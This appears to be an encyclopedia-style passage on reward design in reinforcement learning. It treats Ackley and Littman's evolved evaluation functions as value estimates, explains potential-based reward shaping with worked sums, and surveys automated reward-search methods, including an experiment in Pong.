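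Later researchers give the 1991 work fairly limited credit. Singh and colleagues describe it as closer to their aims than most other research on rewards, but add that it "directly evolves secondary reward functions" and has no theoretical framework. The 2010 article cites it as one of several interesting studies of evolutionary search for rewards that did not address questions about motivation, and names a 2008 study by Elfwing and colleagues as the closest to its own work. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, place Ackley and Littman in the same line of research as Singh and colleagues. These remarks recognise the simulation as a predecessor, but they are not evidence that the theory grew out of it.

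### An inherited estimate of value

Here, a primary reward is built in, like the pleasure of eating. A secondary reward is a learned prediction of primary reward, such as the appeal of the place where food usually appears. Adding up the signals that Ackley and Littman's evaluation function produces shows why it counts as secondary, even though it is built in and fixed for life.

The reinforcement signal in ERL is the change in the evaluation, $r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$. Over a life of $T$ steps, the signals add up to

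$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (E_1 - E_0) + (E_2 - E_1) + \dots + (E_T - E_{T-1}) = E_T - E_0$$

Every evaluation between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. If evaluations lie between 0 and 1, the total for a whole life lies between −1 and 1, even if the life lasts 25,000 steps.

Suppose an agent's evaluation is 0.3 on open ground, 0.7 beside a plant and 0.8 just after a meal, then sinks back to 0.3 as the agent uses up its energy. The signals for this cycle are $+0.4$, $+0.1$ and a series of small losses that add up to $-0.5$, so they total zero. After 75 such cycles the total is still zero, while a reward of 1 per meal would total 75. Unlike the total primary reward in the theory of optimal rewards, the total of the ERL signals therefore does not measure how well the agent has lived.

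What the evaluation resembles is a value function, an estimate of how much reward an agent can expect in future from its present situation. Many learning methods use a signal of the form

$$\delta_t = p_t + \gamma V_t - V_{t-1}$$

where $p_t$ is the primary reward, $V_t$ is the value estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If the agent's situation turns out better than it expected one step earlier, $\delta_t$ is positive and the last action becomes more likely. With no primary reward, no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and $V = E$, this is exactly the ERL signal. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo likewise describe the output of the evaluation network in their rule-based agents as an internal estimate of the value of a state.

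An ordinary learner corrects its value estimates from experience. If sweet berries become poisonous, an agent with a primary reward for being nourished can learn to lower its estimate for berries. An ERL agent can't, because it has no primary reward to check its evaluation against. Its evaluation stays fixed during its life, and only selection can correct it. But the inherited evaluation gives the agent some guidance from its first step, before it has eaten anything.

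Singh and colleagues instead use the reward to capture what is the same in all environments, such as the usefulness of water, and learned value estimates to capture what is particular to one environment, such as where the water is. An inherited value estimate cannot include the current location of food. ERL agents can manage without that information because their inputs describe the world relative to their own position, so a nearby plant to the east is a good sign anywhere on the grid.

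The signals cancel when summed, but the agent can still learn from each one. CRBP, the agents' learning rule, uses only the sign of each signal and applies it only to the last move. One large rise and a hundred tiny falls can cancel in the sum, but the rule treats them as one success and a hundred failures. Because the agents don't try to maximise a lifetime total, their evaluations can guide their behaviour even though that total is always small.

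### Potential-based reward shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell put the same cancellation to use in 1999. Engineers often want to give a learning agent hints, such as a small bonus for approaching its target. But a bonus can become a goal in itself, and the agent may then circle around to collect it repeatedly. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The engineer chooses a function $\Phi$ that rates each state $s$, and adds to the reward at every step the amount

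$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

With the usual discounting, these bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second term is the same whatever the agent does, and the first shrinks towards zero over a long life if $\gamma$ is below 1. An agent gains nothing by going in circles. The bonuses can speed up learning without changing the best long-run behaviour.

Without discounting, the ERL signal is a shaping reward with the evaluation as its $\Phi$, but there is no main reward for it to shape. If a programmer gave ERL agents a more far-sighted learning method that maximised the undiscounted total, they would learn to maximise only their evaluation at the moment of death. Their inherited goals guide them as intended because their learning rule looks back only one step. Evolution in the simulation was therefore fitting goals to a bounded learner, about two decades before Sorg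 and colleagues argued that designers should do so.

If the far-sighted agents discounted the future but the signal remained a plain difference, the evaluations would not fully cancel. Each intermediate step would add $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}E_t$ to the total, so time spent in good situations would count a little. With a discount factor of 0.99, each of these evaluations would have about a hundredth of the weight it would have as an ordinary reward.

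Shaping is closely related to inherited value estimates. Singh and colleagues cite a proof by Eric Wiewiora that adding shaping rewards has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as changing its starting estimates. Learning gradually replaces those estimates, so the influence of shaping fades. An ERL agent's evaluations do not fade, because no learning process acts on them.

This fading limits what shaping can do. In the experiment with empty boxes, a shaping reward for opening them would help only if its influence lasted until the food arrived. In the world with the invisible worm, the agent gets stuck because its faulty model makes staying put the best way to pursue a reward for eating. Shaping would still leave staying put as the best choice, so the agent needs a reward that permanently changes what it tries to do.

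Sorg found that the best shaping reward falls short of the best reward overall for some agents and environments. He also compared rewards with the ratings that game-playing programs commonly give to positions, only at the furthest point they can plan to. These ratings are value estimates, much like an ERL evaluation. For the planning agents he studied, rewards could do everything the ratings could, and they did better in several tests, including the board game Othello. This suggests that a creature able to inherit primary rewards has more options than one that inherits only a value estimate.

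### Automated search for rewards

Testing every reward function soon becomes impractical. Each reward function in the box experiment assigns a number to each of seven situations, so trying ten values for each situation would mean testing ten million candidates. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000, using the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try.

Niekum and colleagues returned to evolutionary search in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010). Genetic programming mutates and recombines small computer programs, which in this case computed a reward from what the agent observed. The search doesn't need a list of candidates in advance, and agents learned better with the rewards it found than with the task's natural reward. The method has the same two levels as ERL, but the experimenters score each reward function explicitly.

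*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for adjusting the reward while the agent is alive. The method estimates how a small change in each part of the reward would affect the designer's measure of success, then adjusts the reward in the direction that improves that measure. The extra computation at each step is roughly proportional to the computation the agent already does. The method is far faster than waiting for generations to pass, but it requires access to the designer's measure throughout the agent's life. The creatures in artificial-life simulations have no such access to their fitness.

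In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh extended this approach to agents that adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. They still describe computing the optimal reward as a big challenge. In some cases theory can replace the search. Sorg derived a reward for agents that keep track of how uncertain they are about the world but can't plan well enough to use this knowledge. He proved that rewarding them for visiting the places they are most uncertain about makes them explore efficiently.

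The link between what a search selects for and what the resulting reward pays for can be surprisingly loose. Muszyński and colleagues searched for rewards in the video game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth. Each reward function paid either 0 or 1 depending on whether the ball was in play, had passed the opponent or had passed the agent. That allows eight reward functions, and the search repeatedly discarded the worst performer for each of three aims:

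| Aim of the search | Ball in play | Ball past the opponent | Ball past the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win points | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the rally going | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lose points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward function selected for long rallies also rewards winning the point, which ends the rally. The one selected for losing is zero everywhere, so the agent learns nothing from it, and an untrained agent loses nearly every point anyway. Several other reward functions did about as well at losing, and the program broke ties at random, so it matters little which one was selected. Still, someone who examined only the all-zero function could not tell that the search had selected it for losing.

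In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) build on REvolve, a system that used language models to evolve reward functions. They instead evolve update rules, the code that turns an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. In Ackley and Littman's world, this would mean evolving CRBP and keeping the evaluation function fixed. A new learning rule can also change which reward is best. Sorg and colleagues call an agent boundedly optimal if its reward and its other settings are jointly the best available within its limits. Finding such an agent would require searching over both at once.
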